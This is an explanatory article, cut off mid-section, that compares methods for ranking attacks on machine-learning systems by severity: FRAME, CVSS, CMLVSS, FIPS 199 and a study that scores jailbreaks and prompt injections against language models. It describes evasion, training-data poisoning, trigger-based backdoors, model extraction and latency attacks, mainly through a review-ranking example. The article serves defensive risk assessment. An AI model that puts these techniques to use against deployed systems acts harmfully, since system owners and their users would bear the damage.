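# Ranking attacks on deployed machine-learning systems by severity: expert scores and system-owner judgement

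## What is being ranked, and who does the ranking

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system deliberately manipulates its inputs, training data or parameters, or probes its outputs, in a way that does harm or gives the attacker information. Researchers have described many such attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 preprints on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. No security team can defend a deployed system against every known attack at once, so teams rank the attacks and address the highest-ranked first. The ranking usually rests on some mix of expert scores, published success rates for each attack, and the judgement of the people who run the system about how much harm a given failure would do.

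Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) applied *FRAME*, a method for ranking attacks on a particular system, to a model that scores buyers' reviews on a shopping site for quality, usefulness and relevance. Each product page shows the reviews from the highest score to the lowest. The attacker poses as an ordinary buyer who can post reviews, and might push a dishonest review to the top of the page, slow the scoring so that new reviews appear late, or copy the model. The site's developers can't deal with all of these at once, so they have to decide which to address first. On a scale of 0 to 10, FRAME gave 5.984 and 5.593 to two ways of manipulating the order of the reviews, 2.849 and 2.737 to two ways of slowing the model, and 2.682 to copying it.

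### The attacks

Evasion means altering an input to a deployed model so that the model misjudges it. For example, a fake buyer posts a review, checks where it lands in the list, then rewords and reposts it until a worthless review reaches the top, or a damaging one reaches the top of the list for a rival's product.

Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data or the model's parameters. Suppose the site retrains its model on recent reviews and uses readers' "helpful" votes as labels. The fake buyer can then post reviews and vote for them to shape the next version of the model. In a backdoor attack, which is one type of poisoning, the model gives the wrong score to any review that contains a trigger, such as a certain keyword, symbol or formatting pattern, but scores other reviews much as before. In clean-label poisoning, another type, the attacker controls the training examples but not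 their labels, which is a more realistic assumption when somebody else does the labelling.

In a resource-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that make the model use excessive time, energy or money (NIST calls this an "energy-latency attack"). On the shopping site, the attacker can time how long a posted review takes to appear, and then write reviews that take longer.

The remaining attacks extract information. In model extraction, the attacker queries the model until they can build a copy that gives similar answers, even if its internals differ. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards something else. On the shopping site it would be, since a seller with a copy of the model could test reviews on it before posting any. Membership inference establishes whether a particular record was in the training set. Training minimises a model's error on its training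 examples, so a simple method is to conclude that a record was among them if the model's error on it falls below a threshold. This hardly matters for a published product review, but in a medical study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone discloses the diagnosis. Data reconstruction recovers the content of the training data, which on the shopping site might include reviews that the platform never meant to display.

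These are families of attack, and a ranking may divide them much more finely. Shapira and colleagues work from a list of more than seventy entries because they split each family by what the attacker knows about the model and can see of its output. Evasion alone has five entries. The finer division makes sense because two versions of the same attack can differ enormously in how hard they are to carry out, but it also lets near-identical attacks fill several places in a top five.

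### Integrity, privacy and availability

Security researchers sort attacks by what they violate. Vassilev and colleagues use three headings for predictive systems, which classify or score things, as the review model does. An integrity violation makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. (Traditional computer security calls this "confidentiality", but the machine-learning literature mostly uses "privacy" for both kinds of leak.) An availability breakdown disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to the service. For generative systems, such as chatbots, they add a fourth heading, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. The review model writes nothing and has no such restrictions, so the first three headings are enough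 for it.

Evasion falls under integrity, while extraction, membership inference and reconstruction fall under privacy. Poisoning does not fit under any single heading because the word "availability" has been ambiguous since the early literature.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks on filters that separate hostile material from harmless material, such as spam filters and intrusion detectors. An integrity attack gets hostile material through the filter as a false negative. An availability attack causes a denial of service, usually by making the filter block harmless material (false positives). A spammer can attempt either by poisoning the training data. If the spammer first sends innocuous messages containing the words of a planned advertisement, the filter learns to associate those words with legitimate mail. Filling obvious spam with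 everyday words makes the filter start blocking normal mail, because it learns to associate those words with spam.

A year later Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, widened the definition of an availability attack to cover errors of both kinds, when there are so many that the system becomes "effectively unusable". They also added privacy as a third violation. Their main example was a dictionary attack on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter. The attacker sends messages containing a very large vocabulary, and once the filter has trained on them it marks legitimate mail as spam. The user is then likely to switch the filter off and see the spammer's advertisements, which is the same result an integrity attack would have had.

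"Availability" has two senses. An attack can harm it by making the service slow, expensive or unreachable, or by making its answers useless even though they arrive promptly. Vassilev and colleagues use both senses. They define availability in terms of timely access, but they also class as an availability attack any poisoning that degrades a model across all its inputs. Shapira and colleagues also use both. Under availability, they ask the owner how bad it would be if an attacker drove up resource use for all inputs, for certain inputs, or during training, and how bad it would be if the model gave wrong outputs for every input. On the shopping site, that last case would put malicious or unhelpful reviews at the top of every page and hide the good ones, though the pages would load as fast as ever.

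The difference matters for general claims about availability. The developers of the review model thought availability attacks were less serious than integrity attacks because users or administrators would soon notice the problem and fix it. Both availability attacks in their top five were slowdowns. They may be right about slowdowns, but people might not notice a badly ordered list as quickly.

### What the attacker knows and sees

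A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Researchers make this strong assumption chiefly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, describe this attacker as someone who uses the public interface like any legitimate user and can only send queries and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the parameters. The fake buyer is close to a black-box attacker.

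Black-box attackers differ in the feedback they get. An attacker with score feedback sees the model's confidence as a number, and can estimate which small changes to the input help by watching how that number moves. An attacker with decision-only feedback sees just the final answer and has to search for the boundary where it flips, which is slower. The shopping site shows a review's place in the list but not its score. Shapira and colleagues treat this as decision-only feedback, although a place among forty reviews surely reveals more than a yes or no. If the site printed the score beside each review, attackers could use the easier score-based method.

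Recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A program can easily send that many to an online service, but it is a lot when every query is a product review posted from a buyer's account. An attack that looks easy in the literature can therefore be difficult to carry out on a particular system.

The attacker can get around this problem by collecting public reviews and training a substitute model on them. The attacker then uses full access to the substitute to craft an adversarial review, and posts only that review. Attacks that work on one model often work on another because different models learn overlapping decision boundaries. The second-ranked attack on the review model, which scored 5.593, was of this type.

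All of this depends on who the attacker is. Tidjon and Khomh separate insiders, usually people the organisation trusts, from outsiders. An employee who can overwrite the model's parameters doesn't need to post a thousand reviews, so a ranking for that employee would look quite different from one for the fake buyer. Each ranking therefore holds for one threat actor with stated access and knowledge, and a team worried about several actors needs several rankings.

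### Impact, likelihood, risk, severity and urgency

People use the terms impact, likelihood, risk and urgency loosely, which causes problems when ranking attacks. Impact is how much harm a successful attack would do. Likelihood is the chance that the attack happens and succeeds, though some methods estimate only the chance that it would succeed if someone tried. Risk combines impact and likelihood. Vassilev and colleagues define it as a measure of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. Urgency is how soon someone has to act.

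Expert scores and the system owner's judgement can diverge widely over a backdoor in the review model. For example, a dishonest seller might try to plant reviews that will teach the model to favour a particular phrase, on a site that retrains the model every Friday.

- The impact would be high, because anyone who knew the phrase could put any review at the top of any page.
- The likelihood is low, because the site filters its training data and few of the planted reviews will get through.
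- The risk is therefore middling.
- The urgency is high, because on Thursday the developers can still delete the suspicious reviews, and by Saturday they may have to find and remove a backdoor from a trained model.

The backdoor is severe if severity means harm alone, but moderate if severity also includes likelihood. Neither definition is enough to decide what to do before Friday. Shapira and colleagues calculate likelihood and impact separately, multiply them to get a risk score, and then describe the resulting list as ranked "in order of severity". The arithmetic is sound, but a reader who takes "severity" to mean harm will misread the list. An attack can rank low because it would do little damage or because it would probably fail, and those call for different responses.

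### What experts know and what owners know

Experts in adversarial machine learning know which attacks exist, what each one requires and what it violates, but most developers do not. The review model's developers know that anyone can see the order of the reviews, but they may never have realized that this is enough feedback to run an evasion attack.

A system's owner knows whether a customer's review can end up in the training set, who checks the data before training, and how often the model changes. An outside expert can only guess at these things, and is even less able to judge harm. Among the systems that Shapira and colleagues examined was a malware classifier for email, where privacy attacks ranked unexpectedly high. They found that the reasons lay outside machine learning, in regulatory requirements and the sensitivity of the mail.

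In their method, the system owner fills in a questionnaire about the system, the chosen threat actor's access to it, and the harm each kind of breach would do, rating that harm from very low to very high. Experts supply a single table, used for all systems, that links each attack to the conditions it needs and the harms it causes. The attacks' success rates come from published papers.

The "system owners" in this study were developers and researchers who worked closely with each model. They are well placed to say how often it retrains, but it is much less clear that they are the best judges of how much a manipulated review page would harm the company or the sellers who depend on the page. A lawyer or a sales manager might judge that harm differently.

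Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the application. A taxonomy can list the attacks, but someone still has to rank them, and there are three main views of how to do it. The first is to give each attack one score that applies to every system, using weights set by experts, much as the base score of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) does for software flaws. The second is to score the attack on the particular system, as FRAME does, so that the same attack can rank first for a shopping site and last for a hospital. The third is to replace the score with decision rules, as in Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), where a few questions about the case lead to an action instead of a number.

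## Scoring the attack itself, with weights set by experts

### One score for everyone

Someone works out a general score once, and everyone can use the same number. Suppose a supplier has sold the same spam classifier to two hundred companies, and researchers find a way past it. The supplier can score the attack once and send the result to all of them, including the many that have nobody able to score it. An insurer can compare two of those companies, because a 7 means the same thing at both. The score also doesn't depend on the system's owner, who may have reasons to understate a problem.

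Security teams already work this way with ordinary software flaws. CVSS, maintained by the non-profit FIRST, gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) provides base ratings for flaws in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so a company can look up a flaw instead of assessing it. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the current version, vendors and analysts normally supply these ratings because they know the flaw best. Organisations that use the software can then adjust the score for their own environment. Each score comes with a string of abbreviations showing every rating behind it, so anyone who disagrees can find the rating to dispute. The system assumes that different analysts would rate the same flaw alike, which researchers have tested.

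### The CVSS base score

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity, not risk. The score combines exploitability and impact ratings. The exploitability ratings cover how the attacker reaches the system, what protections they must get around, what other conditions must hold, what privileges they need, and whether another person has to do something. The impact ratings record the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists six impact ratings, each High, Low or None, because the rater judges each kind of loss once for the vulnerable system and once for other systems that suffer as a result. FIRST includes human safety in the impact on other systems, so a crash caused by a misread road sign could enter the score. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* lists scores from 4.0 as Medium, from 7.0 as High and from 9.0 as Critical.

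Neither confidentiality, integrity nor availability has a heavier weight built in. This is easiest to see in version 3.1, which many teams still use and which has an explicit formula. For an attack whose effects stay within one system, it is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each takes the value 0 for None, 0.22 for Low or 0.56 for High. Swapping any two of these values leaves the impact unchanged. The base score is the sum of the impact and an exploitability figure, rounded up.

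Anyone can post a review over the internet on the shopping site from the previous section, so a rater might give the fake buyer the highest exploitability figure, 3.9. If the rater marks the attack's main harm as High and the other two harms as None, the impact is 3.6 and the total is 7.5. The total is the same whether the attacker reorders the reviews, slows the model or copies it, whereas FRAME scored reordering about twice as high as slowing or copying. A rater who thinks the slowdown is only a Low loss of availability would reduce its total to 5.3, but the general score has no finer settings than None, Low and High.

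Version 4.0 has no such formula. FIRST sorted the possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets, had experts compare examples from different sets, and used their answers to rank the sets. Expert opinion therefore shapes the CVSS scale too, although users see only the final score.

Some of FIRST's rules suit ordinary software better than machine learning. The rater assumes that the attacker already has advanced knowledge of the target and, if an attack works only in a certain configuration, that the target has that configuration. Attack complexity does not include the time or the number of attempts an attack takes. These rules make sense for a bug that behaves the same way in every copy of a program, but they leave out much of the difference between attacks on the review model, such as whether the attacker has seen the model's parameters or has to post one review or a thousand.

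What counts as a loss of integrity is also unclear. An adversarial review makes a model that is working as built give a wrong answer, without changing any file or stored data. The rater has to decide whether that is a total loss of integrity, a partial one or none.

### CMLVSS: listing what makes an attack severe

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) presents the Common Adversarial ML Vulnerability Scoring System (CMLVSS), a score designed specifically for machine-learning attacks. CMLVSS keeps the CVSS idea of a general score but replaces the CVSS attributes with new ones weighted by security experts.

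They arranged the attributes in a hierarchy with four categories at the top:

- The attacker model covers what the attacker must be able to reach and what they must know. Each of these divides again into data and model, and then into single items, such as access to the training data or knowledge of the algorithm.
- Attack impact consists of tampering (integrity), information disclosure (privacy) and denial of service (availability).
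- Attack complexity depends on the pipeline around the model. It is harder to attack a model if the company validates its data, or tries each new version on a small share of live traffic before switching over (A/B testing).
- Attack performance is the attack's success rate.

An attack's severity score rises with its impact and success rate, and falls with its complexity and how much it requires of the attacker. Other things being equal, an attack that needs the model file therefore scores lower than one that needs only the public interface.

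Here, "denial of service" covers both kinds of availability failure, slow answers and useless ones, so an expert asked about it might have had either in mind.

The hierarchy also saves work. Comparing twelve attributes in pairs takes 66 comparisons. If they fall into four groups of three, an expert needs three comparisons within each group and six between the groups, or 18 in total.

### From comparisons to weights

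Bitton and colleagues gave their experts an Excel questionnaire. In one question, the experts compared how hard it is for an attacker to get access to surrogate data (a dataset resembling the real training data) and to sensor data. They answered on a nine-level scale, indicating which is harder and by how much. The researchers turned the answers into weights using the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a method for group decisions developed by Thomas Saaty. On AHP's usual scale, 1 means that two items matter equally and 9 means that one matters overwhelmingly more.

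Suppose an expert is comparing the three harms. She considers tampering twice as bad as disclosure and four times as bad as denial of service, and disclosure twice as bad as denial of service. These invented answers fill a table in which each entry shows how many times worse the row is than the column:

| | Tampering | Disclosure | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Disclosure | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
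| Denial of service | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Dividing any column by its total gives the weights 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. All three columns give the same weights because the answers are consistent with each other. If tampering is twice as bad as disclosure, and disclosure is twice as bad as denial of service, then tampering must be four times as bad as denial of service.

People's answers are rarely this consistent. Suppose the expert changes her last answer and says that denial of service is twice as bad as disclosure. The table's columns are no longer proportional to each other, so AHP takes the weights from the table's principal eigenvector. This is the set of weights w that satisfies Aw = λw for the largest possible λ, where A is the table. The weights become 0.584 for tampering, 0.184 for disclosure and 0.232 for denial of service.

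The same calculation shows how badly the answers conflict. For a consistent table of n items, λ equals n, and it grows as the answers conflict more. Here n is 3 and λ is 3.217. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), or 0.109. Dividing this by the average index for tables filled in at random, which Saaty put at 0.58 for three items, gives the consistency ratio:

0.109 / 0.58 = 0.19

The usual limit for the ratio is 0.1, so this expert's answers fail. If her only mistake had been to exaggerate, by saying that disclosure was four times as bad as denial of service instead of twice, her answers would have passed with a ratio of about 0.05. Disclosure's weight would have risen from 0.286 to 0.345.

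Bitton and colleagues checked the ratio while the experts were answering. Any expert whose ratio exceeded 0.1 had to revise their answers, and by the end every expert was below the limit at every level of the hierarchy. Because the procedure required these revisions, the low ratios don't show that the experts had clear views to begin with.

Revision can also change the ranking. The expert in the example could repair her table in three ways, all of which bring the ratio to zero. She could go back to her original answer, which puts denial of service last. She could decide that tampering and denial of service are equally bad, which gives each a weight of 0.4 and puts disclosure last. Or she could raise tampering to eight times as bad as disclosure, which puts denial of service second. The ratio can show that something in the table is wrong, but not which answer, and an expert who wants to finish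 the questionnaire may change the one she entered last.

### Agreement between experts

Each expert now has a set of weights. Before averaging them, Bitton and colleagues checked whether the experts agreed, using Kendall's W. This statistic runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. If m experts each rank n items, then

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

To get S, add up the ranks each item received, subtract the average of these totals from each total, and sum the squares.

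For example, three experts all put tampering first. Two put disclosure second, and the other puts denial of service second. The rank totals are 3 for tampering, 7 for disclosure and 8 for denial of service. Their average is 6, so S is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. This makes W 0.78, even though the experts disagree about the order of two of the three harms.

The eight experts in the study, who came from adversarial machine learning and cybersecurity, reached a W of 0.75. Bitton and colleagues count anything above 0.6 as strong agreement. For eight people, a W of 0.75 means that the rank correlation between pairs averaged about 0.71, so their rankings were similar but far from identical. The study reports only one W for the whole exercise, so it doesn't show how closely the experts agreed about the harms. Much of the agreement may have come from easy questions, such as whether it is harder to steal a model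 file than to find some similar data. W also uses only the order of the items, so two experts can agree perfectly by this measure even if one thinks tampering is slightly worse than denial of service and the other thinks it is nine times worse.

### From weights to scores

Finally, Bitton and colleagues averaged the experts' weights and calculated each attack's score as a weighted average of its attributes. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the attacker model has a weight of 0.5, impact and complexity 0.2 each, and performance 0.1. Each attribute is rated from 0 to 1, where 1 makes the attack most severe. An evasion attack that needs very little access gets 0.9 for the attacker model. It causes tampering, so its impact is 0.571 under the weights in the first table. With 0.5 for complexity and 0.6 for performance, its total is 0.724, or 7.2 out of 10. A poisoning attack that causes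 both tampering and denial of service has a higher impact, 0.714, but it needs access to the training data, so it gets only 0.4 for the attacker model. With the same complexity and performance ratings, its total is 0.503, or 5.0 out of 10. Its higher impact adds only 0.029 to the total, while its lower attacker-model rating subtracts 0.25.

The real weights work in a similar way. The items for access and knowledge add up to about half of the total weight, and access to the model file alone accounts for 0.144. The experts gave the three harms 0.171 in total (disclosure 0.081, tampering 0.066 and denial of service 0.024). A CMLVSS score therefore mostly reflects how little an attacker needs, and only slightly how much damage they would do. This is a strange meaning for "severity", though the score could still help a team that wants to know which attacks the most people could carry out.

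Bitton and colleagues published these scores, among others:

| Attack | CMLVSS score |
|---|---|
| Model extraction through queries | 8.0 |
| Evasion with decision-only feedback | 7.9 |
| Black-box membership inference | 7.7 |
| Evasion with score feedback | 7.6 |
| White-box evasion | 6.9 |
| Poisoning (eight variants) | 5.6 to 6.8 |

Evasion with decision-only feedback ranks as more severe than evasion with score feedback, although it is slower and harder to carry out. It ranks higher because more systems reveal a decision than a score, so more attackers can use it. Someone choosing defences for a single system might reasonably want the opposite order.

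Bitton and colleagues explain that poisoning scores low because the attacker must be able to write to the training set. That is a high barrier for a model trained once on data in a locked database. On a shopping site that retrains its model on customers' reviews, anyone with an account can write to the training set (although the site may filter what they write). The general score for poisoning is lowered for an access barrier that this site doesn't have.

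Some of the published scores are also hard to explain. The article's text describes transfer-based evasion that uses similar data as one of the most severe attacks, but its table gives that attack only 7.1. A version that uses the real training data, which is harder to obtain, gets 7.6. The two figures may have been swapped. Adding denial of service to tampering raises the score for one kind of poisoning from 6.3 to 6.8 but leaves another at 5.6, and the article doesn't show the calculations that would explain the difference.

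The gap is larger for availability. Bitton and colleagues list slowdowns as a threat, but none of the attacks they score is a slowdown. The low weight for denial of service affects only the poisoning attacks that degrade the whole model. CMLVSS therefore doesn't show where a resource-latency attack would rank, although its weights suggest that impact would add little to such an attack's score.

### Using the scores in an attack graph

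Bitton and colleagues also fed parts of CMLVSS into an attack graph, a diagram of every sequence of steps that could lead an attacker to a goal. Their example is a small company network in which the attacker wants the model to misjudge an input. The attacker can either use evasion alone or exploit flaws in the web server and the database and then poison the training data.

For each path, they multiply the chance of success at every step by the impact. The evasion path gets 0.61 × 0.33, or about 0.2. The poisoning path gets 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66, or about 0.1. They conclude that the company should close the evasion path first, even though poisoning does more harm, because the attacker must succeed at more steps on the poisoning path.

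The impact figures in this example count each harm as one third instead of using the experts' weights, so tampering is 0.33, and tampering with denial of service is 0.66. With the experts' weights, rescaled so that the three harms add up to 1, the paths would get about 0.24 and 0.08, which keeps the order the same and widens the gap.

The success figures are less reliable because the article's example contradicts its equation. In the example, an attack with low performance has a 0.35 chance of success, which makes sense. The equation, printed earlier, assigns 0.35 to high performance and 0.71 to low, probably because it was copied from a CVSS equation in which "high" refers to difficulty. Using the equation as printed would give both paths a score of about 0.20, and the scores would no longer support the recommendation.

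### A test on attacks against language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, argue that existing scores are a poor fit for attacks on large language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, and scored them with four systems:

- CVSS, in version 3.1.
- DREAD, an older Microsoft scheme that averages five ratings out of 10: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.
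- The OWASP Risk Rating, from the Open Web Application Security Project, which multiplies likelihood by impact. It uses fifteen factors, including damage to reputation and violations of privacy.
- SSVC, the decision-rule method.

Three language-model systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) rated the attacks, because human specialists would have taken months or longer to assess every one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the systems' answers and checked the reasoning themselves.

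They then measured how much the ratings varied. For numerical factors they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For factors with named values they used entropy, which is zero when every attack gets the same value. Most factors varied little. For instance, the eight extraction attacks had damage ratings between 7 and 9, with a coefficient of variation of about 9%. In CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks had "Network" as the attack vector. The researchers concluded that the existing systems cannot properly tell these attacks apart.

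The attack vector is a good example in their favour, because a factor that takes the same value for nearly every attack cannot help anyone rank them. But Mansour Bahar and Wazan calculated the variation separately within each type of attack, where similar ratings may well be right. All eight extraction attacks, for example, have a High loss of confidentiality because they all take confidential information. Low variation is a fault only if the attacks differ in severity, and the study has no independent measure of that.

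A security team also has to choose between types, so it matters whether the scores differ from one type to another. Averaging the eight printed scores in each type gives the following:

| Type of attack | CVSS | DREAD | OWASP | SSVC "Immediate" (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreak | 7.7 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Black-box jailbreak | 7.0 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 7.1 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 7 |
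| Evasion | 6.9 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Extraction | 7.5 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 8 |
| Membership inference | 8.2 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 6 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 7 |

(A jailbreak gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and a prompt injection slips the attacker's instructions into its input.)

The criticism holds for DREAD, whose averages are all within half a point of each other, and for SSVC, which put 47 of the 56 attacks in its most urgent category. It is much weaker for CVSS and OWASP. Individual CVSS scores range from 5.3 to 9.3, and the OWASP average for poisoning is 50% higher than the average for evasion. The bigger problem is that CVSS ranks membership inference well above poisoning, while OWASP ranks poisoning first. A team's priorities would therefore depend on which standard it had adopted, and the study doesn't show which ranking is better.

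The printed CVSS scores also don't always follow from the ratings beside them. Two black-box jailbreaks are listed at 7.2, but the formula gives 5.8, and another is listed at 5.4, but the formula gives 3.7. Correcting these scores would spread them further apart, which weakens the claim that CVSS cannot separate the attacks.

None of the 56 attacks is rated as causing any loss of availability under CVSS. Like CMLVSS, this study leaves out slowdowns, and its raters treated poisoning as affecting only integrity and confidentiality.

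### Language models as raters

The choice of raters raises further doubts. To check their method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the models score nine known software flaws. The models matched all the official CVSS ratings for seven of them. But these flaws dated from 2014 to 2019 and their official ratings were public, so the models may have seen the ratings in training, which would not be possible for new attacks.

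The researchers also steered the models. GPT-4o first rated white-box jailbreaks as harming only confidentiality. It revised this answer after the researchers asked whether the attacks didn't also target integrity, given that they manipulate the model's internal calculations. A typical attack in this group would score 4.0 with a low loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, but it scores 7.5 with a high loss of integrity. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical OWASP ratings, the researchers asked for distinct ones and got them. Some of the variation in the study therefore exists because the researchers requested it, while averaging three raters would have removed some, and it is hard to say which effect was larger.

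Later work on ordinary software flaws suggests that the evidence given to a model affects its scores. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes NeuroSploit, a program that uses language models to attack a Windows practice network and then scores the flaws it finds. When models rated each flaw by its general class, their CVSS scores differed from the experts' by 0.74 points on average, and four findings were off by two severity bands. When the program calculated scores from what the attack had achieved, such as whether it had cracked a password and what that account could do, the average difference fell to 0.12.

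Mansour Bahar and Wazan's raters worked from published descriptions of attacks, without a target system to examine, so they were closer to rating classes of attack. CMLVSS also gives each class of attack a single score, although human experts set its weights. Nobody has shown that the result carries over to machine learning. If it does, a general score could be off by enough to reorder most of the CMLVSS table, where the top four attacks are within 0.4 points of one another.

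### Keeping difficulty and harm apart

OWASP has since adapted CVSS to AI agents in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses only the exploitability half of CVSS. It breaks an attacker's goal into steps, along with the defences that could block them, and rates how hard each step is. To rate a step, the researchers look for a published software flaw that involves the same technique and borrow its CVSS 3.1 ratings. They assess the harm separately for each goal.

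This avoids the main weakness of CMLVSS, which can rank an easy attack that does little damage above a difficult one that does a lot. It also keeps much of the appeal of a general score, because the difficulty ratings come from public records and other teams can reuse them. But every step needs a software flaw that resembles it. The CVE catalogue has many close matches for breaking into a database, but it may have none for rewording a product review until a model overrates it.

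## Scoring the attack on a particular system

### The case for local scoring

A general score cannot show whether an attack is possible on a given system or how much it would harm the people who depend on that system, and both vary greatly between systems. Someone can fool a driverless car by putting a sticker on a road sign, but that attack is impossible against a model that only reads text. Customers can try to poison the review model but not a fraud model that a bank trained once on its own records, yet CMLVSS gives poisoning the same score for both.

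The harm from a successful attack varies just as much. Slowing down the review model delays new reviews, while slowing down a model that aims a communications satellite's beams worsens the service for everyone relying on it at that moment. Shapira and colleagues scored the same kind of slowdown at 2.849 for the review model and 6.127 for the satellite model. The gap was wider for data reconstruction, which scored 1.468 on a model that ranks products in search results and 6.222 on an email filter, where the attacker might recover other people's mail.

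An outside expert with enough time could find out how a system works, but would find it harder to judge how much harm a failure would do, because that depends on the company's contracts, its regulator and how patient its customers are. The CMLVSS experts had to compare denial of service with tampering for every system at once, and it isn't clear that the question has an answer.

Owners can also update a local score. If the shopping site stops using readers' "helpful" votes as labels, one way of poisoning the model immediately becomes harder, and the developers can rescore that attack.

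Local scoring is less convenient than a general score because a company has to score each of its systems separately, and its scores are hard to compare with another company's. A bigger difficulty is that owners know their systems but usually don't know the attacks, so somebody has to find questions that owners can answer and work out what the answers imply about each attack.

### Rating the system: FIPS 199

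US federal agencies have rated their own systems in a simple way for two decades. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199, defines three levels of harm for a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability:

- Low means a limited effect. The agency can still do its main jobs, but noticeably less well.
- Moderate means a serious effect. The agency does its main jobs significantly less well, or people suffer significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury.
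- High means a severe or catastrophic effect. The agency can no longer do at least one of its main jobs, or people may die.

One of NIST's examples is the control system of a power plant that supplies a large military installation. The system holds live sensor readings and routine office records. The managers decide that false or missing sensor readings would do High harm, that disclosing the readings would do none, and that any loss involving the office records would do Low harm. The system's rating for each objective is the higher of the two levels, so it starts at Low for confidentiality and High for both integrity and availability. The managers then raise confidentiality to Moderate because an intruder might also learn how the control system works.

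A FIPS 199 rating describes a system without considering any particular attack. The plant's managers can learn from it that false readings are a greater concern than leaks, but not which way of falsifying the readings to block first.

### Adjusting a general score: the CVSS environmental metrics

The CVSS environmental metrics combine a rating of the system with a score for the flaw. Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky (2007) objected in *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and Its Applicability* that other scoring systems of the time assumed a flaw did the same harm to everyone. They describe version 2 of CVSS, in which the organisation that uses the software adjusts the score because users are "best able to assess the potential impact" on their own systems.

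The organisation rates how much it needs confidentiality, integrity and availability on the affected system, each as Low, Medium or High. A federal agency can take these ratings from FIPS 199. A Medium rating doesn't change the score, a High rating gives more weight to the loss of that property, and a Low rating gives it less. The ratings can raise or lower the score by up to 2.5 points. A rating has no effect if the flaw doesn't affect that property, so a hospital's High rating for confidentiality doesn't raise the score of a flaw that only crashes a server.

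Version 3.1 works in much the same way. The analyst multiplies each loss by 1.5 if the requirement is High and by 0.5 if it is Low. On the shopping site, reordering the reviews, slowing the model and copying it all had a base score of 7.5 when the rater marked the main harm of each as High. Suppose the site's owner has a High requirement for integrity and a Low one for the other two. The score for reordering the reviews becomes:

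6.42 × (0.56 × 1.5) + 3.9 = 9.3

The score for slowing or copying the model becomes:

6.42 × (0.56 × 0.5) + 3.9 = 5.7

Three quick ratings from the owner have broken the tie, and in the same direction as FRAME's scores.

Organisations can also correct the base score's assumptions about how an attacker gets in. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the base score as a reasonable worst case on a system with no added protection. Its main example is a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device, with a base score of 9.3. The score falls to 8.7 if the device is behind a firewall, and to 7.7 if an intrusion prevention system also protects it. FIRST provides no official list of which protection justifies which change, so each organisation has to decide for itself and defend its decision to its auditors. NVD does not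 supply environmental ratings, since they are specific to each organisation, so a company that never adds its own still has the worst-case score.

For a machine-learning system, these adjustments have the same problems as the base score they start from. They are also coarse, because the owner gives a single availability rating that covers both slow answers and useless ones. The owner of a shopping site that could tolerate late reviews, but not a scrambled list on every page, cannot record that difference.

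### FRAME: one system and one threat actor

FRAME starts with the system and doesn't use a general severity score. Shapira and colleagues designed it so that owners only fill in a questionnaire and a program does the rest.

Before answering, they choose one threat actor, such as an employee, a customer or an outside attacker. Ten of the eighteen questions about feasibility are directly about that person, for example how easily they could submit inputs or find data similar to the training set. The other eight are about the system, such as how often the company retrains the model. None of the questions about harm mentions the threat actor. A team that worries about both the fake buyer and a disgruntled employee could therefore keep its answers about harm and redo only the rest.

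But it would need to read the remaining questions carefully. One of the eight is about how secure the model's parameters are against unauthorized changes. The right answer for the fake buyer may be "Very Secure", but an engineer who updates the model every week can change the parameters without breaking in.

### The questions about harm

The owner rates eleven possible harms from very low to very high:

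- Three concern integrity. The model might give wrong outputs for particular inputs that the attacker picks, for any input containing a hidden trigger, or for a whole class of inputs, such as every review on a certain topic.
- Four concern privacy. The attacker might find out whether a record was in the training set, learn general characteristics of the training data, recover the data itself, or copy the model.
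- Four concern availability. The model might use excessive resources on every input, on certain inputs or during training, or it might give wrong outputs for everything.

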